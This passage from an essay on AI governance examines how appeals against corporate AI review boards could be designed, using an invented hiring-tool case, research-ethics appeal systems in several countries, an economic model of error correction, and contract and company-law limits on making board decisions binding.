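If boards require revisions to far more projects than they reject, an appeals process that covers only rejections leaves out most of their decisions and probably most of their mistakes. It also lets a board avoid an appeal by setting a condition that makes the project pointless. Suppose the board approved the hiring tool on condition that recruiters read every application in full. The tool would save no work, the chain would drop it, and the team would have no rejection to appeal. The University of Utah closes this gap by letting investigators contest revisions as well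 as disapprovals.

Often the research team only needs a chance to reply to the panel. An ESR panel asked a group of sea-level researchers how they would share their findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained that living near an ice sheet did not expose communities to greater sea-level change, and the panel dropped the question. The researcher who described this appreciated that the panel had not insisted on an answer just to complete a form.

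Allowing a full appeal against every revision would be slow and expensive. In 2023/24, 70% of English applications received provisional opinions, which comes to roughly 1,100 studies, not counting drug trials. If a tenth of those teams had appealed, a separate body would have had to hear over a hundred cases that year, some of them about the wording of a leaflet. Easy appeals would also weaken the board's bargaining position, because a team that expects to have a revision overturned has little reason to accept it.

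It seems sensible to let a team ask the board to reconsider any revision, but to allow an appeal to another body only when the revision would defeat the project's purpose or make it too expensive to run. The project should stay on hold during a challenge, since otherwise the team could launch without the safeguard. Some bad revisions would still go unchallenged. For example, a team that has to launch in October may accept a pointless condition because contesting it would take until November.

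## How appeals against review boards are designed

A company that allows appeals has to decide which decisions can be appealed, along with other parts of the process. The supermarket chain, for example, could have made each part of its appeals process for the hiring tool narrower or broader.

| Question | A narrow appeal | A broad appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | The project team | The team, other employees and people the project affects |
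| Which decisions? | Rejections | Rejections, required revisions and approvals |
| On what grounds? | The board broke its own procedure | The board reached the wrong conclusion |
| What can the appeals body do? | Send the case back to the board | Replace the board's decision with its own |
| By what deadline? | Two weeks after the decision | Two months, or later if new evidence appears |
| How many times? | Once | Again whenever there is new evidence |
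| What happens to the project meanwhile? | A rejected project stays off | A rejected project stays off, and the appeals body may also pause an approved one |

Real systems combine features from both columns. In Sweden, for example, a research institution can challenge any part of a rejection, but the people it wants to study cannot appeal.

### A fresh review or a check for errors

A panel that checks only for procedural errors asks whether the board followed its own rules. It might find that too few members attended, that someone with a conflict of interest voted, or that the team never had a chance to reply. A panel that carries out a fresh review decides for itself whether the project should go ahead.

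The board that rejected the hiring tool broke no rules, so a panel that could look only at procedure would have to dismiss the appeal, even if its members were sure that one unusual store explained the whole disparity. A panel allowed to review the case afresh could rerun the test without that store's applications and judge the tool on the result.

The US National Commission wanted any appeals body to look only for prejudice or unfairness. Sweden chose fresh review instead, and its government explained the choice in the bill that proposed the system, *Etikprövning av forskning* (Regeringen, 2003). A national appeals board examines both the substance of a decision and whether the first board handled the case correctly. It makes its own assessment from the file. If the scientific evidence is inadequate, the board can ask for more or send the case back.

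In a 2023 case, the appeals board, Överklagandenämnden för etikprövning, assessed the merits of a study as well as checking for procedural mistakes. The study concerned SIRVA, a shoulder injury that can follow vaccination. The board asked the researchers for more information and noted that only 50 to 60 publications existed on the subject. It then considered what the study might add and how far searches of medical records and registers would intrude on people's privacy.

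Under fresh review, a team may save its best evidence for the panel. If the panel then reverses the board's decision, nobody learns whether the board would have agreed had it seen the same evidence. The chain could avoid this by requiring the team to show new evidence to the board first. The board might approve the hiring tool after seeing the analysis of the odd store, which would make an appeal unnecessary.

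A middle option is for the panel to consider the substance but reverse the board only if its decision was clearly wrong, which leaves close cases to the board. For a new AI board, this seems better than a purely procedural appeal, because the board may have few written procedures that a team could accuse it of breaching.

### Why an appeal to the boss is an override

Suppose the chain lets the team "appeal" to the head of recruitment, who wants the tool running before the Christmas hiring season. This is an override, because the person deciding has a stake in the launch. Calling it an appeal would also let the chain claim later that the tool passed two reviews, when it failed the only independent one.

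Sending the appeal to a more senior executive helps only a little, because even the chief executive, though further from the project, still answers for the company's costs. An executive who gained nothing from the launch could perhaps hear a real appeal if required to apply the same criteria as the board and give written reasons. Few companies will have many such executives, so they usually look outside the chain of command for someone to hear appeals.

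Sweden designed its research ethics appeals board to be independent. Under the amending act *Lag om ändring i lagen (2003:460) om etikprövning av forskning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2018), a current or former judge chairs the board, and the other six members are four scientists and two representatives of the public. The government appoints all seven for fixed terms, so the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, which makes the first decision, has no say in who reviews its work.

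Some Swedish agencies, including the National Board of Health and Welfare, wanted the ordinary administrative courts to hear these appeals. The government replied that the ethical questions were hard to separate from the scientific ones, so the appeals body needed scientists and lay members as well as a lawyer. It also thought a body hearing only these cases would be better at building up precedents. The appeals board's decision on the ethics of a study is final. However, the board also enforces the Act, and a research institution can challenge its enforcement orders and prohibitions in an administrative court.

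Other countries have used existing committees to hear appeals. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research* (Hemminki, 2016) compared England, Canada, Finland and the United States around 2010, mainly through interviews with experts, and the details may have changed since. In England, researchers could appeal a rejection to the national office that oversaw the committees. The office sent the application to another local committee for a second review rather than reviewing it itself. Researchers could also resubmit to a different committee without appealing.

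In Canada, where the interviews were all in Ontario, a researcher first discussed the problem with the committee. If they could not agree, the researcher could go to an appeal committee within the same institution. The main document for Canadian committees was the Tri-Council Policy Statement, from the country's public research funders.

Finland offered much less. A Finnish committee technically issued a statement rather than a legal decision, so there was nothing to appeal. Researchers could ask the committee to consult a national committee for a second opinion, but the national committee had no formal power over local ones. They could also resubmit the study to the same committee. Yet according to Hemminki, the local committee's statement was "tantamount to a decision" when researchers sought permission for their work.

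A Finnish-style second opinion seems to suit an advisory AI board, since giving further advice takes little effort. But managers may come to treat the board's advice as a requirement. A team would then be bound by it in practice and still have no right to contest it, because the board had formally only given advice.

The English arrangement would suit a company with several boards, for example one for each country where it operates, because a second board would already know how to review a project. The company should choose which board hears the appeal, though. If teams can pick, they can keep resubmitting a bad project until they find a lenient board.

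Most companies have only one board, if they have any. They could ask three or four outsiders to serve on a panel when a case comes up, or several companies could share a panel. Such a panel need not be expensive. Statskontoret, an agency that studies Swedish public administration, reviewed the country's small decision-making boards in *En form för kollektivt beslutsfattande* (2024). It found them a cost-effective way to bring together highly qualified people, mainly because the members do not work full time.

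### Deadlines and pauses

A deadline for the team to appeal stops old disputes from coming back months later. The appeals body needs a deadline too. NEM, Norway's national research ethics committee for medicine and health, hears appeals against the country's seven regional committees. According to NEM's *Årsmelding 2025*, the median appeal that year took about six weeks. One case, in which the members disagreed and the written decision took a long time, raised the mean to ten weeks. There were 14 appeals, so if the other 13 averaged six weeks, that case took more than a year.

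Such differences matter to a product team. If the hiring tool's team appealed in early September, a six-week appeal would end in mid-October, but a ten-week appeal would end in mid-November, when much of the Christmas hiring would be over. The panel could promise a decision within six weeks and publish its full reasons later.

In Sweden, a rejected research project cannot start during an appeal, because covered studies need approval before they begin. Under the 2018 text in Svensk författningssamling, decisions take effect immediately unless the authority decides otherwise. An AI board can copy this rule for new products, since waiting only leaves the team without a tool it has never had.

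Deciding what to do during an appeal is harder when the system is already running. Suppose the board withdraws its approval from software that sends ambulances to emergencies. Switching the software off while the team appeals could hurt people if the dispatchers no longer know how to work without it. The appeals panel could let the software run for a few weeks with a dispatcher confirming each choice. The hiring tool needs no such exception, because recruiters can go back to reading applications.

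### How dissenting members can send up an approval

So far, the person appealing has wanted a project to go ahead, and the same is true under Swedish law. Only the research institution may appeal, and only against an unfavorable decision, such as a rejection or an approval with unwelcome conditions. Nobody can appeal if the authority approves a study without conditions.

The government had looked for someone who could appeal approvals. The Disability Ombudsman wanted disability organisations to be able to do so, and an administrative court of appeal thought the right should belong to anyone a decision concerned and went against. The government answered that, legally, an ethics decision concerns only the applicant. It considered having an ombudsman represent the public, but an inquiry into the existing ombudsmen was under way, and it put the idea aside.

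It gave the power to dissenting board members instead. Under section 29 of the Ethical Review Act, if the members reviewing a study disagree about the outcome, any three of them can make the authority hand the case to the appeals board, and the majority cannot refuse. The full group has sixteen members: a chair who is or has been a judge, ten scientists and five representatives of the public. If only nine take part, the minimum, two are enough. The authority attaches a statement, which the government intended to explain each side's views and reasons, and the appeals board decides the case.

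Three members who think a study is too dangerous can therefore temporarily block its approval, even if the other thirteen want to approve it. The researchers cannot start because the authority has not yet made a decision. A minority that wants to approve a study can also use section 29. Both Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2003:460) om etikprövning av forskning* (2021) and the government's instructions to the appeals board, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:1068) med instruktion för Överklagandenämnden för etikprövning* (2022), keep these cases among the board's duties.

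The government did not want to reserve the handover power for the public's representatives, because that might have suggested that scientists could not be trusted to question research. It also denied that a handover was an appeal, because members of a deciding body should not normally be able to appeal a decision they helped to make, whereas under section 29 they act before there is a decision.

The National Board of Health and Welfare and one of Sweden's courts of appeal opposed the idea. One objection is that an applicant who loses after a handover cannot appeal, while other applicants can get a second decision. The Swedish government expected most of these cases to raise new problems and thought the written account of the disagreement could make up for the missing stage. This is only partly convincing, because the account helps the appeals board understand the case but does not help an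 applicant if that board gets it wrong.

Section 29 also doesn't help when a board is unanimously wrong. If nobody on the chain's board had wondered how the hiring tool treated people with gaps in their work history, nobody would have dissented. The Swedish authority can let the chair or another member decide simpler cases alone. In those cases there is presumably no minority to object.

### How many cases reach an appeals body

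Denmark's figures suggest that disagreement inside committees can supply many of the cases an appeal body receives. In 2009, CVK, the country's central research ethics committee at the time, received 3 appeals and 7 "disagreement cases", which were apparently cases that had divided a regional committee. In 2010 it received 12 appeals and 7 disagreement cases, the highest total in many years, according to CVK. Disagreement cases made up 14 of the 29 cases over the two years. One of them needed no ruling because the regional committee in the Faroe Islands reconsidered the study and approved it first. CVK had 15 cases in what seems to be 2011.

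Norway had a comparable number of appeals in 2025, at 14. In the Netherlands, the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025), lists one form for appealing against a local committee's decision and others for objecting to a decision by the central committee, CCMO. CCMO's *Medisch-ethische toetsing* records 1,207 new research files in 2024, but it is not clear how many led to an appeal. Sweden's appeals board has had to report to the government on its work every year since 2022, so Swedish figures should exist.

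Reversal rates with a year and a denominator do not seem to be readily available for Sweden, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands or the UK. NEM does not say how many appeals succeeded in 2025 or how many decisions applicants could have appealed. Readers therefore cannot tell from these caseloads how often appeals bodies change a first decision, let alone how often they are right to do so.

Teams choose which decisions to appeal, presumably the ones that look weakest, so a reversal rate would probably overstate how often boards reject projects by mistake. If NEM had reversed 7 of its 14 decisions, that would not mean that half of all rejections in Norway were mistaken.

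The low number of appeals does not show that applicants are happy, either. Hemminki suggests that some rights of appeal may go unused because researchers fear the consequences. A drug company, for example, may worry about its next trial or its application to sell the drug. A product team that will be back before the same board in three months has a similar reason not to appeal. Virginia Commonwealth University's two years without a case could mean that researchers were content, afraid or unaware of the appeals committee.

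### Letting employees and affected people appeal

The Swedish government refused appeals against approvals for a legal reason that need not apply to a company, because a company writes its own rules and can decide whom a decision concerns. A decision to use the hiring tool concerns, in any ordinary sense, the people the tool will rank.

If only project teams can appeal, every successful appeal loosens a restriction. The appeals panel then corrects the board only for being too strict, and board members may gradually learn to approve doubtful projects. A panel that also hears appeals against approvals can correct the board for being too lenient as well, if it can require revisions or stop the project.

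Employees are often best placed to bring such an appeal. An engineer on the hiring project might know that the team ran the test three times and showed the board only the best result. The engineer would take a serious risk by saying so, since the head of recruitment may decide the engineer's next promotion. The panel should therefore accept appeals in confidence and investigate the facts itself, so that the case does not depend on the engineer's testimony.

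Job applicants face a different problem. A woman who spent four years caring for a parent might apply to the chain, hear nothing, and not know that software ranked her application. Even if the chain tells her, she can see only her own result, so she can't find out that people with employment gaps generally do worse. A right of appeal is of little use to her unless someone else can examine the data.

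The chain could appoint an advocate for applicants, much like the ombudsman that Sweden considered. This could be an outside lawyer or a charity that helps carers return to work. The advocate would see the test results and the board's reasons, and would have two weeks after an approval to appeal before the launch. After that, the advocate could still appeal if the recruiters' logs showed a new problem. Applicants would send complaints to the advocate, who could spot a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

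The chain could also copy section 29 but would have to adjust the numbers. Three members out of sixteen is 19% of the board. On a board of seven, two members would be 29% and one would be 14%. Two seems better, because otherwise a single member who disliked hiring software on principle could send every such project to the panel.

If any appeal against an approval could stop a launch, a rival team or an angry former employee could hold up a good product for weeks. To prevent this, the panel's chair could screen appeals and take only those that identify a specific harm the board missed or misjudged. If two board members referred the case, the launch would pause automatically. For any other appeal, the chair would decide whether to pause it, depending on how serious the harm might be and how easily the company could undo it.

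### Whether appeals are worth the trouble

The simplest argument for appeals is that they are fair, because a team that has spent a year on a product can put its case to people who have not already rejected it. Appeals may also correct mistakes, although it is hard to say how many without data on reversal rates.

Supporters also expect appeals to make decisions more consistent. Norway's NEM works toward this by publishing its decisions in a searchable database and discussing finished cases twice a year with the leaders of the regional committees. Sweden kept its appeals board small partly because the board's main task was to set precedents.

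Yet in 2017 the Swedish government proposed merging the country's six regional boards into the single authority that now exists, partly to make decisions more uniform (Regeringen, *En ny organisation för etikprövning av forskning som avser människor*, 2017). More than a decade of appeal precedents had apparently not made them uniform enough. An appeals body that hears only a dozen or so cases a year has few chances to set precedents. A company with a single board would probably gain more consistency from a good record of that board's decisions than from an appeals body.

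Appeals also take time away from other work. In 2025, NEM could not finish revising its guidelines on genetic research and on including women in studies, because appeals had to come first. It removed the guidelines on women, which dated from 2001, from its website because they were out of date. By contrast, Denmark's CVK noted in 2009 that having so few cases left it free to work on coordination and questions of principle. A company that also asks its appeals panel to write guidance should set aside separate time for that.

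The effect of appeals on the board is harder to predict. Members who expect a reversal may give in early. But if the panel usually upholds the board's decisions, appeals may strengthen the board. An executive will find it harder to dismiss a rejection as the view of a few cautious people once a second group has looked at the evidence and agreed.

How well an appeal works depends largely on whether the company can find people to hear it who are willing to disappoint its executives. If it cannot, it would do better to let teams ask the original board to reconsider. Although that board would be reviewing its own decision, it would not be trying to launch the product.

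## When an appeal corrects mistakes and when it lets harm through

An appeal can reverse a board's mistaken rejection of a good project. But teams with harmful projects can appeal too, and a fallible appeals panel will approve some of those projects. Whether appeals do more good than harm depends on how accurate the panel is, which teams appeal, and how the harm from approving a bad project compares with the loss from rejecting a good one.

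### An invented example with 100 projects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's board reviews 100 AI projects, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are acceptable. The board stops 80% of the harmful projects and mistakenly stops 10% of the acceptable ones, so it wrongly approves 4 projects and wrongly rejects 8.

Now suppose that all 24 rejected teams appeal to a panel that is as accurate as the board and judges each project independently. The panel approves 90% of the 8 acceptable projects, so wrongful rejections fall from 8 to 0.8 on average. It also approves 20% of the 16 harmful ones, so wrongful approvals rise from 4 to 7.2 on average.

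Appeals have reversed the rejection of 7.2 acceptable projects and 3.2 harmful ones. They are worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does less than 2.25 times (7.2 ÷ 3.2) as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The supermarket chain would lose £200,000 a year in savings if its board wrongly rejected the hiring tool. With these error rates, an appeal makes sense if a wrongly approved tool would do less than £450,000 of damage a year. Applicants would bear most of that damage, so the chain may be tempted to underestimate it. Wrongly approving software that dispatches ambulances could kill people, and would probably do far more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

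The general condition for appeals to pay is:

(1 − q) · a · s_g · r_g · L > q · b · s_h · r_h · H

- q is the share of projects that are harmful.
- a and b are the board's rejection rates for acceptable and harmful projects.
- s_g and s_h are the shares of rejected teams that appeal, with g for acceptable ("good") projects and h for harmful ones.
- r_g and r_h are the shares of those appeals that succeed.
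- L is the cost of a wrongful rejection, and H is the cost of a wrongful approval.

The left side is the value of the projects that appeals rescue, and the right side is the harm they let through, both averaged over all submitted projects. In the example, the two sides are 0.072 times L and 0.032 times H, so the threshold is again 2.25. If half of the projects were harmful instead of a fifth, the threshold would fall to about 0.56. Appeals would then do more harm than good even if both mistakes were equally bad.

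The condition leaves out the cost of the hearings. If L is £50,000 and H is £100,000, the rescued projects are worth £360,000 and the released ones cost £320,000. The company gains £40,000 from 24 appeals, so the appeals lose money overall if each hearing costs more than about £1,700.

Other arrangements give quite different results with the same 100 projects, if every reviewer is as accurate as the board and judges independently:

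| What happens after the board decides | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 8 | 4 |
| Every rejected team appeals once | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 75% of acceptable and 25% of harmful rejected projects appeal | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Every rejected team appeals, and appeals again to a new panel if it loses | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| A panel rehears every project and its verdict replaces the board's | 8 | 4 |
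| A panel rehears every project and a third group settles disagreements | 2.2 | 2.1 |

### Why it matters who appeals

If 75% of the rejected teams with acceptable projects appeal, but only 25% of those with harmful ones do, the panel hears 6 acceptable projects and 4 harmful ones. It overturns the rejection of 5.4 acceptable projects and 0.8 harmful ones, so the threshold rises from 2.25 to 6.75. The panel is no more accurate than before; the threshold rises because teams with acceptable projects are more likely to appeal.

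An influential economic argument for appeals relies on this kind of sorting. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that people who lose in court have information about whether the court made a mistake, and that a right to appeal uses this information. Appeals are also cheap because the higher court sits only when someone appeals, whereas better trials would cost more in every case.

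*Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) points out that the argument's two main assumptions are that losing parties know whether the court made an error and that the appeals court is more accurate than the trial court. Under these assumptions, nobody appeals a correct decision, so appeals cannot create new errors. In the formula, s_h is zero, so the right side is also zero.

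Even someone who knows the court made no error may gamble on an appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argues that for only people the court has wronged to appeal, the cost of appealing must be lower than their expected return but higher than the expected return to anyone else. A fee or subsidy can bring the cost into that range.

Suppose approval is worth £100,000 to a project team. An appeal is worth £90,000 to a team with an acceptable project and £20,000 to a team with a harmful one. If preparing the appeal costs £5,000 in staff time, both teams will appeal. A £30,000 appeal fee, paid from the team's budget, would deter only the team with the harmful project.

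A flat fee can deter the wrong teams because projects differ in value. A team with a harmful product worth £1 million would pay the fee for a 20% chance of approval, while a team with an acceptable project worth £30,000 would give up. A fee proportional to the project's value would solve this in theory, but it would give teams a reason to understate that value.

Product teams also probably don't know when the board is right. The hiring tool's team reported the disparity honestly and still wanted to launch. People who have spent a year on a product may sincerely believe in it whether or not it is harmful. If so, teams with harmful products and teams with harmless ones will appeal at similar rates. Shavell's argument works better when the team knows facts that the board doesn't, such as an error in the test data.

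*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (Schwartz, 1995) raises a different problem. If only wronged parties appeal, a rational judge will infer that every appellant is right and reverse every decision. Parties with bad cases will notice and start appealing too, so appeals will no longer separate wrong decisions from right ones. Shavell answers that procedural rules should stop judges from treating the appeal itself as evidence, but Schwartz doubts that rational judges would comply. In his 1996 reply, Shavell reports that the civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason. A company's appeals panel has no such tradition, so the company should at least require the panel to give written reasons based on evidence about the project.

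An inexpensive preliminary review can filter out weak appeals. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives an example in which a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. On these figures, a case with less than about a 23% chance of success should be dropped at once. A case with a chance between 23% and 69% should get a preliminary review, and a stronger one should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell would let appellants choose, because they have some idea of their chances before the court reviews the case.

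This model counts every reversal as a benefit, but in the example of 100 projects, 3.2 of the panel's 10.4 reversals release a harmful project. A panel chair who screens appeals should therefore consider how much damage a mistaken reversal could do, as well as the team's chance of winning.

### Second chances and second checks

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organizing reviewers who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a polyarchy, a project needs only one acceptance, so if one firm rejects it, a second can still accept it. In a hierarchy, two bureaus must both accept it. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p².

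A board with an appeals panel works like a polyarchy. With the error rates in the example, it approves 99% of acceptable projects and 36% of harmful ones. A hierarchy, in which both bodies must approve a project, would approve 81% of acceptable projects and 4% of harmful ones.

The 1985 working-paper version of the article includes a way to choose between these arrangements. If two reviewers look at every project, the arrangements give different results only when the reviews are mixed. A polyarchy accepts these projects and a hierarchy rejects them, so the choice depends on which projects get mixed reviews. Among the 100 projects, 14.4 acceptable ones and 6.4 harmful ones would, and the ratio of acceptable to harmful projects is again 2.25.

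By the same threshold, if a wrongful approval does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the company should use its second hearing to check projects the board has approved instead of hearing appeals against rejections. This would stop 3.2 of the 4 harmful projects that got through, but cause 7.2 more wrongful rejections.

If the panel rehears every project and its verdict replaces the board's, these effects cancel out. The company pays for twice as many hearings and ends up with the same number of mistakes, because the panel's verdicts are only as good as the board's.

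To reduce both kinds of mistake, the company has to combine the verdicts. If a third group settles the cases where the board and the panel disagree, wrongful rejections fall to 2.2 and wrongful approvals to 2.1, but this takes about 221 hearings instead of 100. According to *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), enough reviewers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly if each one's judgment were better than random, and only cost prevents this. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best size for a committee and how much agreement it should require.

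Repeated appeals are much harder to justify. After one appeal, the projects rejected twice include 12.8 harmful ones and only 0.8 acceptable ones. Another appeal to a new panel would approve 2.6 harmful projects and 0.7 acceptable ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is less than about 0.28 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A harmful project that gets three independent reviews, each with an 80% chance of rejecting it, has a 49% chance of being approved (1 − 0.8³).

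If every rejected team appeals, two-thirds of the projects are harmful even on a first appeal. The panel should therefore require stronger evidence than the board did. Suppose it approves only 65% of the acceptable projects and 5% of the harmful ones. It then approves 5.2 acceptable projects and 0.8 harmful ones, and the threshold rises to 6.5.

Sah and Stiglitz expect reviewers to make this adjustment, since a firm in a polyarchy knows that another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. The adjustment can reverse their results. When reviewers' standards are fixed, a larger share of bad projects weakens the case for a polyarchy. But in one version with adjustable standards and equal stakes, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy when most projects are bad. A company that hides the board's verdict from the appeal panel to keep the panel independent should still tell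 it that every case it hears was rejected.

The board may change its behaviour too. Shavell (2006) argues that the threat of appeal leads first deciders to make better decisions because they want to avoid reversal. Chopard and colleagues agree that this can happen, but their model of criminal trials also includes deciders who care mainly about the final result and may put in less effort once they know someone else will correct their mistakes.

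If the board became careless and stopped only 70% of harmful projects and 15% of acceptable ones, the company would have 8.8 wrongful approvals and 1.2 wrongful rejections, even if every rejected team appealed. The threshold, measured against the careful board with no appeals, would be only about 1.4. The appeals panel cannot correct most of the wrongful approvals, because teams do not appeal approvals.

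### Shared errors and new evidence

All these calculations assume that the panel's mistakes are independent of the board's. But the two groups may have read the same guidelines, trained in the same fields and relied on the same test results. Suppose the panel copies the board's verdict half the time and judges afresh the other half. It would then rescue 3.6 acceptable projects and release 1.6 harmful ones. The threshold would still be 2.25, but the company would get half the benefit from the same number of hearings.

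Errors that the board and the appeal panel share may not affect acceptable and harmful projects equally. If both believe that no software should ever rank job applicants, the panel will approve very few of the acceptable hiring tools that the board rejected. Panel members with different backgrounds would help, but if they know less than the board about employment law, they may also fail to see why the board was right to stop a harmful tool.

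New evidence can make the panel more accurate than the board, even if its members have no better judgment. If the evidence lets the panel approve 95% of the acceptable projects and only 10% of the harmful ones, the panel correctly overturns 7.6 rejections and wrongly overturns 1.6, which gives a threshold of 7.6 / 1.6, or 4.75.

An appeal can let harm through because the team usually chooses the evidence. If a harmful tool has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, a team that runs ten independent tests has a 65% chance of getting at least one good result to show the panel. The explanation for the hiring tool's disparity has a similar weakness, because the team found the odd store only after the board had rejected the tool. The store may be the cause, but with enough stores to choose from, a team might find one to blame for almost any disparity. The panel could ask for the same test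 on 2,000 applications that the team has not yet examined, and decide in advance which ones to exclude.

### One trial before twelve committees

Researchers can measure how much reviewers agree by sending the same project to several of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes exercises called Shared Ethical Debate, in which England's Health Research Authority does this. But committees know when they are taking part, and they may read the application more or less carefully than usual.

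Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided this problem by sending an identical application to 12 UK committees without telling the members. The application was for a real trial that would compare two common practices for premature babies who need a blood transfusion, continuing their milk feeds or stopping them for a while. Doctors did not know which was better at preventing a gut disease that affects about 1 in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it.

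The consent process was controversial because staff would explain the trial to parents and enrol the baby unless the parents opted out. The researchers gave all the committees standardised answers and defended the opt-out design whenever a committee challenged it.

Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it, all three because of the opt-out consent. One of the three called it "recruitment without consent" and rejected the application without any correspondence. Another committee at first thought opting out did "not seem to be ethical", but accepted it after the researchers sent more data. Ten committees, a larger majority, objected to a sentence suggesting that babies might be safer inside the trial than outside it.

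Two of the twelve committees picked at random would have reached the same final verdict 59% of the time. A team rejected by one committee and reassigned at random to one of the other eleven would have had a 9 in 11 chance of approval. This is some evidence that a second reviewer can bring a fresh judgment. Gale and colleagues advise researchers to resubmit to a different committee, with a detailed justification, if they cannot persuade the first.

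The exercise does not show which committees were right. If the opt-out design was acceptable, nine of the twelve were right and an appeal would probably have corrected a mistake. If enrolling babies this way was wrong, the appeal would probably have let harm through. Gale and colleagues think the design was sound, but they designed the trial and wanted committees to accept it.

The result may not be typical of UK committees either. The Health Research Authority invited 88 committees and 27 agreed to take part, and committees that volunteer for a consistency test may differ from those that decline. The disagreement was also about a principle, in a trial comparing two treatments already in wide use. Members of an AI board will sometimes disagree about principles, such as whether software should rank people at all, but they will also disagree about facts, such as whether a disparity comes from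 one store. On questions of fact, a second group with the same data might agree with the board much more often. The exercise is a good reason to test an AI board's consistency with duplicate applications, but it is a poor source of numbers for the formula.

### Appeals for liver transplants

Evidence about what happens after successful appeals is harder to find, but one of the better sources is a study of liver transplant appeals in the UK. National criteria determine who can join the waiting list, and since 2011 doctors have been able to appeal to a national panel on behalf of patients who do not meet them. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined all 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020. The panel approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and doctors withdrew the other 2.

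A non-voting chair screens each appeal. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre that submitted the appeal, and approval normally takes four votes. The panel usually looks for a better than 50% chance that the patient will live at least five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also face more than a 9% risk of dying within a year without a transplant, or have a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Doctors can resubmit a case only with new information.

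Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 received a transplant. Their survival rate was 98% after one year and 90% after five. Hakeem and colleagues compare these figures with national rates of about 95% and 83% for adults having a planned first transplant from a deceased donor. All 10 appeals for children succeeded, and 9 of the children received a transplant, though 3 of them later died.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that the panel did not fill the list with hopeless cases. But the study has no matched comparison group, and half of the adults who received transplants were 39 or younger. The average is also little help in judging borderline cases. A panel that wants a better than 50% chance of five-year survival and sees 90% of its patients survive may be choosing well, or it may be turning away patients with a 60% chance. Nobody can tell which from the study,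 because it did not follow the patients whose appeals the panel declined.

Doctors probably contribute to the high approval rate, perhaps by appealing only when they have a strong case. They have reasons to be selective that a product team may lack. Every liver that goes to one patient is unavailable to another, and the doctors who vote on an appeal have their own patients on the list. An AI panel would need someone like the advocate for job applicants to argue against approval.

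The liver panel also makes exceptions to general criteria, whereas an AI appeals panel would usually reconsider a case that a board has already examined in detail. A closer parallel would be a company that bans a whole category of software, such as tools that infer emotions from faces, and lets a panel approve exceptions. Such a panel would probably grant more appeals than one reviewing a board's decisions, because no one has yet judged the individual case. If it keeps approving the same kind of exception, the company can change the ban. Hakeem and colleagues suggest a similar change for conditions the liver panel has repeatedly accepted.

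An AI company would find it harder than a transplant centre to tell whether its approvals had turned out well. The centre knows whether a patient is alive after a year, but the company may never hear from the applicants its software ranked unfairly. The company can learn more about the projects it declines, though. It could keep running a rejected hiring tool on new applications without showing recruiters the rankings, and check a year later whether the disparity remained.

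## How a company can bind itself to a board's decisions

Without a law like the one that binds American universities to their IRBs, a company that promises to obey its AI review board needs another way to make that promise hard to break.

Schuett and colleagues consider it close to impossible to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Its members are employees, and senior management or the directors can disband it whenever they like. An external board is a separate legal entity, so the company can sign a contract with it that makes its decisions binding.

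### What a contract can enforce

Even with a contract, the company can launch a product that the board has rejected. According to Schuett and colleagues, the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract, which in practice means paying damages. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since courts sometimes order people to keep a promise instead of paying damages. But a board could not count on getting such an order, especially before the launch.

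Damages may also be very small. A court normally awards what the other side has lost, and an outside board loses almost nothing if the chain launches the hiring tool against its decision. The job applicants lose far more, but they did not sign the contract. The contract should therefore state in advance how much the chain must pay for a breach. If the tool saves the chain £200,000 a year, a payment of £50,000 a year would still leave it £150,000 better off, while a payment of £500,000 a year would remove the financial reason to launch. English and American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so the chain's lawyers would have to justify the figure.

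A contract can also let the company's directors override the review board by at least as large a majority as the board's own, an option Schuett and colleagues mention. Suppose the company has nine directors and a review board of seven. If the review board rejects a tool by 4 votes to 3 (57%), six directors must agree to override the rejection. If the vote is 5 to 2 (71%), seven directors must agree, and if it is unanimous, all nine must.

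This makes a confident rejection harder to override than a doubtful one. But it gives board members who want a rejection to last a reason to hide disagreements that others may need to know about. It may also protect the board less than it appears to, because company directors often vote unanimously.

Schuett and colleagues think legally binding decisions would probably make a board more effective, but they expect many companies to oppose them, mainly because the company would lose power. An external board also has trouble getting information, because it relies on public sources and whatever the company chooses to share, and the company may leave out the most damaging facts. The contract should therefore give the board a right to see the hiring tool's test results and the recruiters' logs.

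### What company law allows

The law may also limit how much power a company can give away. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law puts the directors in charge of managing a company, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state.

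Directors can let executives run the business, and the executives can give an ethics board the power to approve launches. But the directors can take back any power they have delegated. They also owe the company duties of loyalty and care, so they take a legal risk if they promise never to use their own judgment on an important question.

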